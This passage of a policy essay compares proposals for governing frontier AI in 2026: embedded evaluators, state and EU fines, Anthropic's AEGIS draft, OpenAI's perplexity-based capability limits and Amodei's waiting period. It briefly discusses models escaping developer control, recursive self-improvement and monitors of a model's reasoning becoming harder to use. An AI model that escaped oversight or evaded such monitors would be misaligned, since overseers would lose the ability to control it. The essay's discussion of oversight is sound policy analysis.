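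Evaluators of this kind could have helped with some of the failures of 2026. They might have questioned the decision to continue the suspicious test in June, or checked whether OpenAI had closed the gaps it found in September. But six people can't follow everything a large developer does, and they have no power to stop it. If the company can end their contract, they may hesitate to publish bad news. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the promises excellent but says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

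If the government licensed auditors and could withdraw a licence for careless work, companies would find it harder to replace them with more lenient ones. The California and New York laws don't include such a licensing scheme. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposed framework for federal law, would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which it describes as going beyond the two states' requirements. Even with licensing, an auditor known to be strict could lose work to a more lenient one if the developer chooses and pays, so the regulator should assign auditors or at least approve each choice.

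### Regulators and the size of the fine

In California, the attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of the state's frontier AI law. New York's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

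A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

chance of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer gains $100 million by releasing a model a month before its safeguards are ready. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million, which is enough to deter it if the chance of being caught is above 1 in 6. Verification therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. Smaller fines still have some use because a developer also has its reputation to lose, but the California and New York fines look low beside the cost of delaying a frontier model.

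Lawsuits after an attack can't replace the fine. A company can't pay for damage far larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst attacks. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want courts to keep holding developers liable for careless conduct, but neither thinks liability alone is enough.

| Design | Sets tolerance | Estimates | Challenges | Decides | Verifies | Punishes |
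|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company committee | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer's leaders or board | Developer | Nobody outside |
| SaferAI's option | Policymakers | Developer | Independent experts | Regulator | Left open | Left open |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer | Evaluators | Developer | Evaluators | Nobody |
| California's law | Developer | Developer | Nobody by law | Developer | State, from reports and whistleblowers | Attorney general, through a court |
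| EU AI Act | Developer | Developer | AI Office and its experts | Developer, but the Commission can intervene | AI Office | Commission |

The EU has the strongest powers of the five, but no law sets a common risk limit, so its officials have to argue about the limit each developer sets for itself. They have held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how they would respond to a developer that argues well for a weak limit. SaferAI's option has a common limit but no detailed plan for what happens after the decision. The two could be combined, with lawmakers setting the limit and the AI Office verifying that developers stay within it and punishing those that don't.

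### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

In September 2026, Anthropic was promoting a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act, that gives a court the final decision on blocking a model. Before a model can be blocked, an evaluator must make a finding, the Commerce Department must be notified, and the government must persuade a judge to issue an order. The developer can't overrule the evaluator.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI*, the danger under the draft must be both foreseeable and imminent, and as severe as the catastrophes in California's law (over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or losses above $1 billion). It must also come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control. PYMNTS points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not be enough.

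Any limit on severity excludes cases just below it, but the draft's lack of a stated probability is a bigger problem. A model certain to cause $900 million in damage would fall outside the draft. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $2 billion in damage, which is an expected damage of $20 million, might be covered, depending on how a judge reads "foreseeable".

The word "imminent" may rule out even more cases. A criminal group might need a year to prepare a biological attack with a model's help. On the day of the model's release, when a restriction would do the most good, nobody could show that the attack was imminent. Court proceedings also take time. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted two days, so it might have ended before a judge received the papers. Courts are better suited to confirming or lifting a temporary restriction already in force than to ordering the first response.

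The AEGIS Act remains a proposal. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, goes further. It would let the authorities stop training and internal use as well as release, and its test is whether a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This test would avoid the problem with "imminent", but "unacceptable" still needs a definition.

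### Why rivals want shared thresholds

A developer that follows a threshold alone loses customers, and attackers may switch to a rival's model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Events in the following months partly supported this warning. Anthropic delayed training its next model and held back new frontier releases, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes. But the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

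In an essay on AI policy, OpenAI also called for shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The company says that pausing its own training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which normally forbids them from jointly limiting what they sell. The Indian Express reports that some people inside the companies have raised this concern, and Amodei wants the government to take part and waive the antitrust restrictions. A waiver should cover only safety limits, not prices or customers. Government involvement also makes it harder for the companies to agree on limits that suit them but do little for the public.

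### OpenAI's proposal: limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman would limit even a well-behaved system because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

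The main measure would be perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower value.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
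|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model produced groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

The middle column is e to the power of minus the log-perplexity, assuming natural logarithms. It shows that small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not exceed it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One candidate for that milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

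Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during the first stage of training, before anyone knows which abilities to test for, and unlike a benchmark, it does not run out of hard questions. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of computing operations misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one measure of progress and quotes a commentator from METR who is unsure it is the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute alone.

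Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of the chance of a billion-dollar attack. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, so a limit of 0.70 can't come from a risk estimate. Perplexity misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning, which a developer can add after the first stage of training. A company could therefore stop that stage at 0.71 and then make its model much more dangerous without crossing the limit. Combining perplexity with tests of the finished model, as OpenAI suggests, would catch some of these gains.

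Different developers also measure it on different texts, and code is easier to predict than poetry. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they were measured on the company's internal code. An agency could solve both problems by testing every developer's model on the same secret set of texts, but it would have to make sure that none of the texts had been in the training data.

OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, how anyone would enforce it or what governments would do. It suggests that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor a model, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve, but it does not define how much monitoring is enough. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

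### Amodei's proposal: a waiting period and safety standards

Amodei published his outline on the same day. It would require risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. Government agencies or auditors they authorise would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check how the safeguards work in practice. Models above a certain level of ability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could halt training or deployment if a model did not.

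Under the most specific trigger, a developer that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and to give people time to study the new model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security research.

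An inspector can check the dates of such a wait, but the rule must define "much more capable", or a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones. The rule also needs a way to tell safety research from research on abilities, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes can serve both.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead could lose all of it by waiting 90 days alone, whereas a wait that applied to everyone would leave the order roughly the same. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies released two generations a year and waited 90 days for each, they could lose six months, the low end of that lead, unless Chinese developers waited as well. The actual loss would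 be smaller because researchers can keep working without the new model, but this risk explains why he also wants an agreement with China.

He doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, what level of ability would trigger each standard, or which agency would decide. It is reasonable to leave these details out of an early outline, but they determine how strict a trigger rule is.

### Who disagrees

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar says slowing development is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban removes the need to choose an acceptable probability, but somebody would still have to test whether a system is too powerful to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that companies can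 build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country.

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the outline but doubts that it has enough force. He asks who would audit the risk reports and who would judge whether they are good enough, since a company could satisfy the wording while revealing little. As a warning, he cites Anthropic's practice of writing one framework for California's law and keeping another for its own decisions.

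Others object to giving the government this power at all. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He argues that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Dividing the six jobs among several bodies, with a right to appeal to a court, addresses much of the concern about officials. The concern about large companies is harder to dismiss when a developer has drafted a bill that would regulate its own industry. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of companies shaping the rules in their own favor by basing the thresholds on public risk estimates instead of any company's current models.

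The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled, but that Democratic leaders have called for a bill and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump can veto a bill. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the call for a slowdown in September, and China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

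Developers could give a shared threshold some legal force before Congress acts. If all the companies covered by California's law put the same threshold in the frameworks they publish under that law, the state could fine any company that ignored the threshold. A company could still change its framework, but it would have to do so publicly, so its competitors would know it had left the agreement.
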